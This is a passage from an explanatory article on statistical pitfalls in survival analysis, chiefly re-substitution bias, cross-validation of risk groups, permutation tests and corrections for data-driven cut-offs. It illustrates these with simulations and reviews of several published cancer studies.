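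Restricted mean survival time does not rely on hazards. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen time, which equals the average time lived within that period. Over the first two years of the example, the high-risk group averages 1.6 years and the low-risk group 1.8. The gap of 0.2 years is significant (p ≈ 0.002), and patients can understand it. But the result depends on the chosen time. If nobody died after the second visit, the high-risk group would gradually catch up, and the two averages would be identical at four and a half years. *A Nonparametric Statistical Method for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (2021) warns of this kind of offsetting. *A simulation study comparing the power of nine tests* left such measures out of its comparison because a poor choice of time point can reduce their power. A researcher who chooses the time after seeing the curves can also choose one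 that gives the result they want.

Omnibus tests are designed to detect a difference of any shape. *K-sample omnibus non-proportional hazards tests based on right-censored data* (Gorfine, Schlesinger and Hsu, 2019) presents one that uses each pair of observed event times to define an interval. The test estimates how many patients in each group had the event inside and outside the interval, measures the difference between groups with a chi-squared statistic, and averages that statistic over all the intervals. Chi-squared values cannot be negative, so early and late differences add up instead of cancelling. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how large the average gets by chance. Plain shuffling is invalid if censoring differs between the groups, so the method includes a correction. In the paper's simulations, the test often had more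 power than its competitors when hazards were not proportional. However, a significant result does not show which group did worse, when, or by how much.

*Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology* (2020) argues that the ordinary log-rank test is not a neutral default, because it gives most weight to the periods with the most events. If many patients are censored early, most of the recorded events will also be early, and a brief initial difference can dominate the result. No other test suits every pair of crossing curves either, since the choice depends on how one values short-term against long-term survival. A p-value cannot determine which group is better for a patient in the two-year example, because that depends on whether the aim is to be alive next year or the year after.

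## What happens when groups are tested on the patients used to build the model?

The log-rank test and its alternatives are valid only if nobody used the outcomes to form the groups. Researchers often break this condition unintentionally by training a model on all their patients, using it to label the same patients high-risk or low-risk, and drawing a survival curve for each label. Statisticians call this re-substitution, which means evaluating a model or cut-off on the patients whose outcomes helped to build or choose it. For models with many measurements per patient, re-substitution gives "highly biased estimates" of how well the groups separate, according to Simon and Subramanian's *Use of Resampling Methods for the Evaluation of High-dimensional Survival Risk Models*.

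### How useless features separate the curves

Suppose researchers measure ten features that have nothing to do with survival. In any one set of patients, some of these features will happen to be slightly higher in the patients who died early, and others slightly lower. A model trained on these patients fits these chance differences as if they were real effects, so patients who died early tend to get high risk scores. Their early deaths then count in the log-rank test as evidence that a high score means a high risk. In new patients the chance differences would not be the same, and the survival curves of the high-score and low-score groups would differ only by chance.

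It is possible to work out roughly how large this effect is. Suppose a Cox model combines k useless features into a score, and there are many more events than features. In the patients used for fitting, the chi-squared statistic for the score averages k instead of 1, because the model picks up a chance correlation from every feature. Splitting the score at its median keeps about 2/π, or 64%, of that. The log-rank statistic for the two groups then averages about

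$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,k + \left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)$$

With one feature the average statistic is 1, as it should be when the features are unrelated to survival. With ten features it is 6.7, well above the 3.84 needed for p < 0.05. On the same approximation, the curves differ significantly about 37% of the time with 5 useless features, 73% with 10, and 97% with 20. With 50 features the average statistic is 32, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

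A larger cohort makes the false effect smaller but no less significant, because the formula does not include the number of patients. With ten features, a statistic of 6.7 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.7 for 100 events and about 1.2 for 1,000 events. The problem is usually worse for random forests and neural networks, which have no simple equivalent of k but can fit many more patterns than a Cox model with the same features.

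Real models normally contain a mixture of useful and useless features. Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated this case. Each of their datasets had 200 patients with either 5 or 50 measurements each, only two of which were related to the outcome. The outcome was yes or no, so there were no survival curves, but the mechanism is the same. They fitted a regression model to each dataset, then measured its AUC in the same 200 patients and, with the weights unchanged, in 10,000 new ones. AUC is the chance that a patient with the event has a higher score than a patient without it. The table gives the medians over 1,000 datasets.

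| Measurements in the model | AUC in the patients used for fitting | AUC in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Adding the 45 measurements made the model perform much worse, even though it appeared to perform much better. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the larger model's AUC appeared to be 0.37 above chance when it was really 0.14 above. Polley and Dignam conclude that researchers should either omit re-substitution results from their papers or clearly mark them as unreliable.

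### Cross-validated survival curves

The obvious remedy is to test the model on other patients or, in a small cohort, to use cross-validation. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers can simply count the errors in the left-out patients. It is less obvious how to cross-validate a pair of survival curves, which describe whole groups. Simon, Subramanian and two colleagues published a procedure for this in 2011, and SISCR's *Validation of Prognostic Models based on High Dimensional Data* (2016), a set of slides from a University of Washington summer course, gives the steps:

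1. Divide the patients at random into, say, ten folds, and set one fold aside.
2. Build the model from the other nine folds alone, and take the median of their risk scores as the cut-off.
3. Calculate the risk score of each patient in the left-out fold, and label the patient high-risk or low-risk by that cut-off.
4. Repeat until each fold has been left out once and every patient has an out-of-fold label.
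5. Pool all the patients and draw one Kaplan-Meier curve for each label.

In the second step, researchers must repeat everything that went into building the model, from scratch, in each round. The SISCR slides list selecting variables, fitting the model, tuning its settings and choosing the threshold. The most common mistake is to select the variables once, using all the patients, and cross-validate only the fitting. Dazard, Choe and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods*, call the result selection bias.

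A simulation that Simon and colleagues designed in 2003 shows how serious this bias can be. It has 20 specimens, each with 6,000 random gene measurements. The first ten specimens form one class and the last ten the other, so no gene truly distinguishes the classes. The model uses the ten genes that differ most between the classes. With 6,000 genes to choose from, each of these ten will typically differ by at least 1.6 standard deviations by chance. A score that adds them up puts the classes about five standard deviations apart, enough to classify almost every specimen correctly.

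If researchers choose the ten genes first and then leave out one specimen at a time, the model will classify nearly all the left-out specimens correctly, because the researchers used those same specimens to choose the genes. The model will be right only about half the time if they choose the genes again in every round. Researchers can describe either procedure as "cross-validation" in a methods section, so a reader has to check whether they repeated feature selection in every round.

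The same procedure works for clustering methods that use survival times. In *Pan-cancer identification of clinically relevant genomic subtypes using outcome-weighted integrative clustering*, the software formed clusters from four folds, then assigned patients in the fifth to those clusters using their molecular measurements but not their survival data. Clusters have no natural order, so the software had to match the clusters from different folds before pooling them. The researchers repeated the process for 50 random divisions of the patients.

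### Why the pooled curves need a different p-value

Cross-validation removes the worst of the bias from the curves, but the ordinary log-rank p-value may still be wrong because the group labels are random variables, as the SISCR slides point out. The log-rank calculation treats the labels as fixed and only which patients die as random. In pooled folds, one patient's label depends on when the patients in other folds died, and their labels depend on when that patient died.

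In the simplest case, the patients are split into two halves and the features are unrelated to survival. By chance, the features may correlate with survival in a similar way in both halves. The model trained on each half then separates the patients in the other half by survival, and the pooled test counts the same coincidence twice. If each half gives z = 1.4 (p = 0.16), the pooled z is about 1.4 × √2, or 2.0, and the p-value falls just below 0.05.

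That example exaggerates slightly, because splitting scores into two labels adds noise that the halves do not share. For a median split of a score that combines many useless features, a rough calculation puts the variance of the pooled z at about 1.6 instead of 1, whatever the number of folds. About one in eight useless models would reach p < 0.05, instead of one in twenty. In half of these cases the "high-risk" patients would live longer, which researchers would probably notice. The error is much smaller than with re-substitution, but it matters for p-values near the threshold.

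A permutation test solves this problem. Researchers shuffle the outcomes among the patients, keeping each survival time together with the record of whether it ended in an event. Each patient's features stay the same, so any remaining link between features and survival is due to chance. The researchers then rerun the entire procedure on the shuffled data, including feature selection, tuning and all the folds, and record the log-rank statistic of the pooled curves. They repeat this 1,000 times to see what statistics the procedure produces when features are unrelated to survival, then compare the statistic from the real data with these.

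The training has to be repeated because it creates the dependence between patients. Shuffling only the finished labels would be much quicker, but it would treat them as fixed, as the log-rank test does, and would give nearly the same p-value.

### A kidney cancer study that shuffled the whole pipeline

Konaté, Li and colleagues (2022) followed this full procedure in *Discovery of pathway-independent protein signatures associated with clinical outcome in human cancer*. They had measurements of 233 proteins in 445 kidney tumours, and 157 of the patients had died. Their model was a LASSO regression, which selects proteins while fitting their weights by setting most of the weights to zero. In each of ten rounds, they used nine folds to rescale the measurements, fit the LASSO and find the median score, then labelled the patients in the tenth. After the last round, they drew the pooled curves and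 recorded the log-rank statistic.

They then shuffled the outcomes 1,000 times and repeated all ten rounds each time. If N of the M shuffled datasets give a log-rank statistic at least as large as the real one, their p-value is

$$p = \frac{N+0.5}{M+1}$$

None of the 1,000 did, so p = 0.5/1,001, or 0.0005. This is the smallest value that 1,000 shuffles can give. (A more usual formula adds 1 to N instead of 0.5, which would make it 0.001.)

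Konaté and colleagues compared the LASSO with an older score, the sum of seven proteins from a pathway that relays growth signals. Both scores reached the minimum p-value of 0.0005, so the permutation test could not show which was better. To measure the size of the separation, they ran threefold cross-validation ten times with different random divisions, which gave thirty left-out groups of patients. The median hazard ratio was 3.3 for the LASSO and 2.4 for the older score, and the median gap in five-year survival was 33 percentage points for the LASSO and 25 for the older score.

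If anything, the comparison favored the older score, because earlier researchers had already found it prognostic in almost the same patients, and shuffling cannot correct for a choice made before the analysis began. Konaté and colleagues also tried to improve the older score by fitting new weights for its seven proteins in each training set, but this did not help. One of the 1,000 shuffled datasets now matched the real result, giving a p-value of 0.0015.

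The main drawback of this method is the amount of computing. A thousand shuffles with ten folds require 10,000 fits, and more if each fit includes a search for the best settings. This is manageable for a LASSO with 233 proteins, but a neural network that takes an hour to train would need more than a year on one machine. Researchers can use fewer shuffles, but with only 100, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.005.

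### Three studies from 2026

Recent studies handle this problem very differently, and their figures alone rarely show how. In *Integrative Survival Prediction in Breast Cancer Using Extracellular Matrix Protease Transcript Signatures*, Babas, Vynios and colleagues (2026) predicted survival from age, cancer stage and the activity of genes for proteases, enzymes that break down the tissue around a tumour. Their model was a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many survival trees. They trained the final forest on all 942 patients, divided the same 942 into thirds by risk score, and compared the three survival curves. The p-value was below 0.0001, and they concluded that the groups were "clinically and statistically distinguishable prognostic strata".

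Babas and colleagues tested their risk groups by re-substitution. They note under their table of the groups that the event counts come from the test set, but the three groups contain 314 patients each and 13, 29 and 93 deaths, which add up to all 942 patients and all 135 deaths. In the study's cross-validation, the forest's C-index averaged 0.90 in the patients used for training and 0.735 in those left out, which roughly indicates the size of the bias. The published curves reflect the higher figure. Even 0.735 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the whole cohort to choose the 15 most promising proteases before they divided it.

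The model still separated patients by risk when Babas and colleagues applied the fixed forest and its cut-offs to 1,979 patients from another breast cancer dataset. The share who died rose from 45% in the low-risk group to 68% in the high-risk group, again with p < 0.0001, but the C-index dropped to 0.581, which their paper discusses frankly. They could easily have drawn fairer curves for the original cohort by using the out-of-fold predictions from the five-fold cross-validation and repeating the protease selection on each fold's training data.

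Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional deep learning for grading and prognostic assessment of intrahepatic mass-forming cholangiocarcinoma*, studied a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver. They trained their model to predict tumour grade from MRI scans and clinical data, without using survival times. They set the cut-off in the 240 training patients and applied it unchanged to 93 patients from a third hospital. Survival data were available for 175 of the 333 patients. The hazard ratios between high-risk and low-risk patients were as follows.

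| Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.45 | 2.95 to 10.07 |
| Validation | 5.67 | 1.70 to 18.95 |
| Both together | 5.55 | 3.21 to 9.58 |

The training curves can have re-substitution bias even though the model never used survival times. The model correctly classified 96% of high-grade tumours and 97% of low-grade ones in the training patients, compared with 79% and 81% in the validation patients. The training curves therefore come close to comparing the pathologists' own grades. Because grade is related to survival, these curves can exaggerate how well the model would separate new patients, whose grades it predicts less accurately.

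The validation result is the one that counts, and it is encouraging because the hazard ratio did not fall. But it is very imprecise, with an interval so wide that it implies no more than about five deaths in one of the two groups. The interval for both cohorts together is narrower because it includes the training patients. Combining the cohorts therefore adds nothing to the validation and may give readers too much confidence in it.

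In the tongue cancer study, Chakrabarty and colleagues carried out every step in each round of cross-validation without the left-out patients. They removed features that nearly duplicated others, kept those with p < 0.15 in a simple Cox model, rescaled them and chose the strength of the LASSO penalty. The C-index for recurrence averaged 0.75 in the training patients and 0.70 in the left-out ones, a much smaller gap than in the breast cancer study.

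Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled the scores from all five rounds and split them at a single median, but the scores came from five different models and may not be on quite the same scale. If one model's scores run high, too many patients in its fold end up in the high-risk group. This is more likely to blur the separation between the groups than to exaggerate it. Splitting each round's scores at the median score of that round's training patients would avoid the problem.

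They also used the ordinary log-rank test on the pooled groups, without shuffling. This hardly matters for their full model. If the variance of the pooled z is about 1.6, the p-value for recurrence would rise from 0.000003 to roughly 0.0002. The weaker results are more doubtful. A model based on all three types of MRI scan, without the pathology report or other data, had a p-value of 0.012 for recurrence, which would become about 0.05. A model based on one type of scan had a p-value of 0.049 for overall survival, which would become about 0.12. These corrections are approximate. A permutation test would have shown whether the weaker results were significant, and it would have been quick to run because a LASSO with 219 patients takes very little time to fit.

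### One held-out set or cross-validation?

A single held-out test set needs no shuffling, because the ordinary log-rank p-value is valid for patients the model has never seen. It also tests one particular model, with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off, which doctors could then use. Ten-fold cross-validation tests ten slightly different models. Researchers normally fit the final model to all the patients afterwards, which leaves no patients to test it on. The cross-validated result estimates how well models built this way tend to perform.

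A single split is weak because the test set is often very small. The breast cancer study held out 30% of its patients, which left about 40 deaths in the test set. In those patients, a model with only age and stage had a C-index of 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.83. The forest scored 0.797 in the same patients, but its C-index ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across five cross-validation folds. Reporting only the single split would have given a rather flattering picture. The tongue cancer study had only about 13 recurrences in each fold, and the standard deviation of its C-index between folds was 0.11.

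A split also leaves fewer patients for training, so the tested model is weaker than one built from the whole cohort. Simon and Subramanian compared several methods of estimating the accuracy of risk models and found larger average errors for a single split than for cross-validation with five or ten folds. Leaving out one patient at a time also did worse than five or ten folds, which they recommend for a wide range of datasets.

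Dazard and colleagues point out that cross-validation estimates vary widely when there are few patients, and they recommend repeating the procedure with different random divisions. Averaging the repeats reduces the variation caused by how patients were divided, but not the variation caused by which patients were in the study. Thirty left-out groups from the same 445 kidney tumours are not thirty independent studies, and the spread of their hazard ratios is not a confidence interval.

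The choice between cross-validation and a single test set depends mainly on the number of events. Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 takes about 65 events, so a test set with 30% of the patients is large enough only if the whole cohort has more than 200 events. The tongue cancer study would have had about 19 recurrences in such a test set, so cross-validation was clearly the better choice there. For a neural network that is slow to train and a cohort with several hundred events, a single test set is simpler and gives a p-value that needs no correction. If the patients come from several hospitals, holding out a whole hospital is more informative than a random split, because a random split puts patients from the same scanners and laboratories in both the training and test sets.

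## What happens when the cut-off is chosen to separate the curves?

Holding out a whole hospital keeps the model's weights independent of the patients used for testing. Researchers lose that protection if they then use the test patients' survival to choose the cut-off for high risk. They can split a risk score at any point, and some splits will separate the curves better than others by chance alone.

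The best-known way to exploit chance when choosing a cut-off is the minimum p-value method. Researchers rank patients by score, run a log-rank test at many possible cut-offs, and keep the one with the smallest p-value. They usually skip the lowest and highest 10% or 20% of scores so that neither group is tiny. Papers often call the chosen cut-off "optimal" and report its p-value as if it had been the only one tried.

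### How often a useless score looks significant

Polley and Dignam used a simulation to measure how often choosing the best cut-off produces a false positive. They gave each patient a random score and an unrelated survival time, skipped the top and bottom 10% of scores, and searched the rest for the cut-off with the smallest p-value. They generated 5,000 datasets for each setting. With 300 patients, the smallest p-value was below 0.05 in 37.3% of datasets when they tried 50 cut-offs, and in 43.3% when they tried 300. A valid test would give 5%. The rate was almost the same with 100 or 500 patients, so using a larger cohort does not solve the problem.

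Fifty independent tests would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time, and 300 would almost always do so. The actual rates are lower because neighbouring cut-offs create nearly the same groups. With 300 patients and 50 cut-offs, moving to the next cut-off relabels only about five patients, and the test result barely changes. If a share a of the patients lies below one cut-off and a larger share b below another, the correlation between the two test statistics is roughly

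$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}}$$

For a useless score, the correlation between the log-rank statistics at two cut-offs is 0.96 when the cut-offs are at the 50th and 52nd percentiles, but only 0.11 when they are at the 10th and 90th. Tests at opposite ends of the range are therefore almost independent, which gives the score several chances to reach significance by luck. A search through 300 cut-offs produces about as many false positives as 11 independent tests.

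### Correcting the p-value

Statisticians have had a remedy for decades, known as maximally selected rank statistics. The ordinary p-value is the chance that a useless score gives a large z at one particular cut-off. The corrected value is the chance that it gives such a large z anywhere in the range searched. Lausen and Schumacher published a formula for this in 1992, building on earlier work by Miller and Siegmund:

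$$p_{\text{cor}} = \varphi(z)\left(z-\frac{1}{z}\right)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{4\,\varphi(z)}{z}$$

Here z is the normal value that corresponds to the smallest p-value, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and ε is the share of patients skipped at each end.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher's *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor* gives an example with 109 breast cancer patients from Freiburg. The score was the S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The smallest p-value was 0.007, at a cut-off of 10.7%. This gives z = 2.70, and with ε = 0.1 the two terms of the formula are 0.107 and 0.016. They add up to a corrected p-value of 0.123, so the evidence for this cut-off is weak.

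Altman and colleagues gave a shorter approximation in 1994. For a search that skips 10% at each end, it is

$$p_{\text{cor}} \approx -1.63\,p_{\min}\,(1+2.35\,\ln p_{\min})$$

For the Freiburg patients this gives 0.122, practically the same as the full formula gives. The table applies the full formula to some other p-values.

| Smallest p-value found | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 |
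| 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0035 |

The smallest p-value from the search has to be as low as about 0.002 for the corrected p-value to reach 0.05. To check the correction, Holländer and colleagues shuffled the S-phase values among the Freiburg patients 100 times and searched for the best cut-off each time. The result was significant in 44 of the 100 shuffles without the correction and in five with it.

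Many researchers don't apply any correction. Holländer and colleagues cite a breast cancer study from 2000 by Linderholm and colleagues, who chose their cut-off for a growth factor by "the lowest P-values and the highest relative risk". Their smallest p-value was 0.0004, which the correction would raise to about 0.01 if they searched the middle 80% of patients. After adjustment for standard prognostic factors, the p-value at the same cut-off was 0.017. The formula was not designed for adjusted tests, but applying it here would give a corrected value of around 0.24.

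*On representing the prognostic value of continuous gene expression biomarkers* surveyed ovarian cancer papers and found two recent methods articles that recommended an uncorrected cut-off search as the default. One of these articles reported 118 results with p < 0.01, but 52 of them were no longer significant in a more robust test.

The correction covers only the search for a cut-off. If the researchers also trained the model on the same patients, they need a permutation test that repeats both the training and the search.

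### The hazard ratio is too large as well

The cut-off with the smallest p-value usually has one of the most extreme hazard ratios, because both depend on the gap between the curves. With a useless score and 100 events, the best z in a search of the middle 80% is typically about 1.9. This biases the hazard ratio from its true value of 1 to nearly 1.5 if the best cut-off splits the patients evenly, and to nearly 1.9 if it puts only 10% of them in one group. In the shuffled Freiburg data, where the true hazard ratio was always 1, the search never produced a hazard ratio close to 1.

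The usual confidence interval for the hazard ratio is also unreliable, because it treats the cut-off as known in advance. Holländer and colleagues simulated datasets of 100 patients and found that, for a score with no prognostic value, the 95% interval contained the true hazard ratio only 59.5% of the time. The interval worked well when the true hazard ratio was 1.8 or more. Choosing the cut-off to separate the curves therefore makes the interval least reliable when the score is weak, which is also when researchers have the most reason to do it.

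They propose two repairs. The first is to shrink the logarithm of the hazard ratio, β, by the factor

$$c = \frac{\hat\beta^2 - \operatorname{var}(\hat\beta)}{\hat\beta^2}$$

This factor is close to 1 when the estimate is large compared with its standard error. The second is to draw new samples of patients from the original data at random, with replacement, and repeat the cut-off search and the shrinkage in each sample. The spread of the results gives a more realistic confidence interval. For the Freiburg patients, the hazard ratio fell only modestly, from 2.37 to 2.10, but the interval widened from 1.27–4.43 to 0.74–5.97.

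Another solution is to cross-validate the cut-off, so that no patient's label depends on their own survival. Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation for selecting an optimal cutpoint*, compared this with a corrected search. Both methods had about the right rate of false positives. The search overestimated the relative risk by about 10% even when the effect was real, whereas cross-validation underestimated it by 5% at most. Cross-validation was more likely to detect weak effects, and the search strong ones.

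### Does a better search help?

The minimum p-value method tests one score at a time. Multivariable methods choose the cut-off using a Cox model that also contains other characteristics, such as age and sex. *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers* (Porthun and Wienke, 2025) tested eight of these methods on 81,000 simulated datasets. In each dataset, the event rate tripled at a single biomarker value, and the study measured how close each method's cut-off came to that value.

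All eight methods tended to place the cut-off too near the median. The bias was worse in small samples, with heavy censoring, and when the true cut-off was far from the median. The two best methods chose the cut-off with the highest chi-squared statistic or the lowest AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Their results were almost identical, as expected, because every candidate model has the same number of variables and so the penalty never changes the ranking. When the true cut-off was 1.2 standard deviations from the median, these two methods were off by 0.02 on average, the ordinary minimum p-value method by 0.05, and methods that maximised the C-index by about 0.15. One variant of the AIC method was off by 1.1 because it put the cut-off close to the median wherever the true one was.

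In real data, the correct cut-off is unknown. When Porthun and Wienke applied the methods to the heart rates of 500 heart attack patients, one method put the cut-off at 83 beats per minute and another at 100. There were 265 patients above the first cut-off and 125 above the second, so 140 patients change groups depending on the method.

Porthun and Wienke did not study p-values or hazard ratios, so their ranking of the methods doesn't show how much each method biases them. Searching for a cut-off can bias both, even when the search finds the true threshold more accurately. The simulation also assumes that a threshold exists. Polley and Dignam argue that risk nearly always changes smoothly with a biomarker. If so, there is no correct cut-off to find, which helps explain why published cut-offs vary so much. Polley and Dignam cite reviews in which "optimal" cut-offs for the S-phase fraction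 ranged from 2.6 to 15, and those for Ki67, another marker of tumour growth, ranged from 0% to 28.6%.

### A cut-off with two descriptions

Sometimes readers cannot tell how researchers chose a cut-off. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *GlioSurv*, predicted survival in diffuse glioma, a group of brain tumours, from MRI scans, clinical and genetic data, and treatment. They trained their model on 713 patients and tested it on 178 others from the same hospital and on cohorts of 84, 470 and 499 from elsewhere. They write in the text that they divided patients with "an optimal cutoff determined by the log-rank test", but in the figure caption that they used the median risk score. Their statistical methods section doesn't make clear which they used.

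The published survival figures suggest that at least some of the splits were probably not at the median, which fits the text better than the caption. If two groups are equal halves of a cohort, the average of their survival rates should be close to the survival rate of the whole cohort, whichever model made the split. In the 470 patients from San Francisco, 12-month survival in the two groups was 81% and 42% for GlioSurv (average 61.5%), 81% and 58% for an image-only model (average 69.5%), and 99% and 65% for a model without images (average 82%). Censoring is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 percentage points between averages for the same patients.

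If the text is right, and the search took place in the test patients, the p-values need correcting. GlioSurv's p-values are all below 0.001 and would be below about 0.025 after correction. Its C-indices of 0.61 to 0.80 do not depend on a cut-off, so the model probably does separate patients by risk. The correction makes more difference to a convolutional neural network, one of the models that Lee and colleagues used for comparison. In the cohort of 84 patients, the network's p-value of 0.03 would rise to about 0.35. Its C-index there was 0.54, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.62, so the corrected p-value is more believable.

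### Cut-offs averaged over folds

Two studies from 2026 used cross-validation to try to avoid the problem, but both added a step that partly reintroduced it. *Multimodal Late-Fusion of Radiomics, Clinical Data, and Demographics Enhances Personalized Survival Prediction* (Helforoush, Jaber and Kachouie, 2026) divided 398 lung cancer patients, of whom 351 died, into low-, medium- and high-risk groups, which required two cut-offs. In each of five rounds of cross-validation, the researchers searched the training patients for the pair of cut-offs with the largest log-rank statistic. They then averaged the five pairs and used the average to label every patient's out-of-fold score.

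Averaging the cut-offs was a mistake because each patient belongs to the training set in four of the five rounds, and that patient's survival therefore helped to choose four of the five pairs of cut-offs in the average. The grouping was not independent of the test data, although Helforoush and colleagues state that it was. It would have been independent if they had labelled each fold with the cut-offs from its own round, which they had already calculated.

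Their best model, which combined scan features with clinical and demographic data, had a log-rank statistic of 22.85. With three groups, the ordinary p-value is about 0.00001. Models using only one kind of data had statistics of 11.4 for scan features, 8.08 for age and sex, and 5.12 for cancer stage. When researchers search the middle 80% of patients for a single cut-off, the statistic has to reach about 9.3 for a corrected p-value of 0.05, and a search for two cut-offs requires a higher value. Averaging may slightly reduce the effect of this selection, but the results for stage and for age and sex still should not count as significant, and the result for scan features is doubtful. The combined model would very likely remain significant after correction, although its C-index of 0.577 means that it orders patients only slightly better than chance.

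The order of the curves is also less informative than it looks, because the search accepted only cut-offs that put the three groups in the expected order of survival in the training patients. This partly guaranteed the same order in the final curves, which Helforoush and colleagues present as support for the groups.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, made the same mistake with ten folds. They studied 409 patients with cirrhosis who were bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet or stomach, 53 of whom died within 28 days. Their model combined blood lactate with the DIC score, which is based on four clotting tests. They chose the cut-off with the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) instead of the log-rank test, but both use patients' outcomes. They averaged the cut-offs from ten training sets "to avoid circular validation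 bias", but each patient was in nine of the ten, so patients' own outcomes still influenced the cut-off used to group them.

Cui and colleagues' average cut-off was a predicted risk of 0.124, compared with 0.123 when they used all the patients at once. They take this as evidence that the cut-off is not a product of overfitting. But any two of the ten training sets share nearly 90% of their patients, so we would expect similar cut-offs anyway. And because the averaged cut-off is so close to the one from all the patients, it creates almost exactly the same groups, including any bias. For the DIC score alone, averaging moved the cut-off from 2.5 to 2.9, which cannot change anyone's group because the score takes only whole numbers.

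In this study the mistake hardly matters. Survival at 28 days was 58% in the 101 high-risk patients and 96% in the 308 low-risk ones, and no search for a cut-off could produce such a gap from a useless score. The cut-off was so stable because the Youden index is highest where the predicted risk equals the overall event rate, provided the model's predicted risks are accurate. Since 13% of these patients died, the cut-off is close to this hospital's death rate, and the same method would probably give a different one in a hospital where more patients die.

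### Cut-offs that leave the tested outcomes alone

The safest choice is to set the cut-off in the training patients and apply it unchanged to the test patients. Researchers can then try as many cut-offs as they like in the training patients, because one that separated the curves by luck will tend to fail in the test patients, as the three-patient group did for Gene76. Polley and Dignam give a good example in Oncotype DX, which uses the activity of 21 genes to estimate the chance that a breast cancer will spread. Its developers set cut-offs of 18 and 31 using the results of one trial, then tested them in another.

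A replication can also support a cut-off that researchers originally chose badly. Polley and Dignam criticise two lymphoma studies that each chose a cut-off for the change in PET scans during treatment and then tested it on the same patients. The criticism is fair for each study alone, but the first chose 65.7% and the second 66%. Applying the first study's cut-off to the second study's patients would produce almost the same groups, so the second study's result (p < 0.0001) is close to a fair test of the first cut-off.

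The median score of the training patients is a simpler cut-off because it needs no search. It may not divide the test patients evenly, which is useful to know. If 80% of the patients at a new hospital score above it, either they are sicker than the training patients or the model's scores have shifted.

Using the test patients' median risk score as the cut-off does not involve their outcomes either, so the ordinary log-rank p-value is valid. But a patient's group then depends on who else is in the sample. The same person could be classed as low-risk among patients with advanced cancer and high-risk among patients with early cancer. Doctors could not use such a cut-off for a single new patient, because there would be no sample to take the median of.

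Patients with the same GlioSurv risk label can have very different survival in different cohorts, regardless of how Lee and colleagues chose the cut-offs. Twelve-month survival in the "low-risk" group was 99% in the first hospital's test patients but 73% in the Pennsylvania cohort, where everyone had glioblastoma, the deadliest type of glioma. In the cohort of 84 patients, the "high-risk" group's twelve-month survival was also 73%.

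A cut-off can also be based on the decision it is meant to guide. If doctors consider a missed death nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission to intensive care, they should admit patients whose predicted risk of death is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of admitting and not admitting are equal. The Youden index also implies a trade-off, but the ratio of survivors to deaths in the data sets it. The cirrhosis study had 6.7 survivors for every death, so the index treats a missed death as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off based on a decision keeps its meaning in a new hospital, provided that the model's predicted risks are accurate there.

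### Comparing only the extremes

Some researchers leave out the middle of the cohort and compare, for example, the top quarter of scores with the bottom quarter. This makes any real association look stronger. For a normally distributed score with a hazard ratio of 1.35 per standard deviation, the approximate hazard ratios between groups would be as follows.

| Groups compared | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
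| Upper half and lower half | 1.6 |
| Top quarter and bottom quarter | 2.1 |
| Top tenth and bottom tenth | 2.9 |

The score is equally good in all three rows. The p-value also tends to be slightly smaller with quarters than with halves, even though half the patients are left out, because the larger contrast more than makes up for the lost events. The test is valid if the researchers decided on quarters beforehand. If they tried quarters, fifths and tenths, they were searching for a cut-off again. Such a figure leaves out the patients in the middle, whose risk is often the hardest to judge. Showing them as a third curve, as Helforoush and colleagues did, is much more informative.

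### What a cut-off throws away

Even a cut-off that was not chosen to separate the curves treats everyone in a group as having the same risk, and treats patients with nearly identical scores on either side of it as different. *On representing the prognostic value of continuous gene expression biomarkers* illustrates this with a score based on 193 genes in ovarian cancer. Splitting the patients at the median score gave two groups with median survival times of 36 and 47 months. Women at the 48th and 52nd percentiles would therefore receive prognoses more than ten months apart, despite having almost the same score.

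The loss of information also makes real effects harder to detect. If the score is normally distributed and the logarithm of the event rate rises linearly with it, a median split keeps about 64% of the information, so a study needs more than 1.5 times as many events to compensate. The ovarian cancer paper's simulations are consistent with this. With 100 patients and a hazard ratio of 1.35 per standard deviation, a Cox model that used the score itself detected the effect 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a median split with a log-rank test. In the real ovarian cancer data, about half of the 1,111 genes that were significantly related to survival in a Cox model lost significance after a median split.

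The loss can be far worse if the relationship is not a straight line. Polley and Dignam examined the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, a blood measure of inflammation, in 605 women with triple-negative breast cancer. In a Cox model that allowed for a curved relationship, the ratio was very strongly associated with survival (chi-squared statistic 37.9, p < 0.0001). When they split the women at the median ratio of 2.52, the hazard ratio was 1.16 (interval 0.89 to 1.52) and the log-rank p-value was 0.27. Kaplan-Meier curves for the two groups would therefore have shown little sign of the association.

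Polley and Dignam also tried 200 cut-offs on the same data for recurrence-free survival. The p-values ranged from almost zero to 0.53, and the best cut-off was 3.95. The smallest p-value was still only 0.00005 after correction, so the difference between the groups was real.

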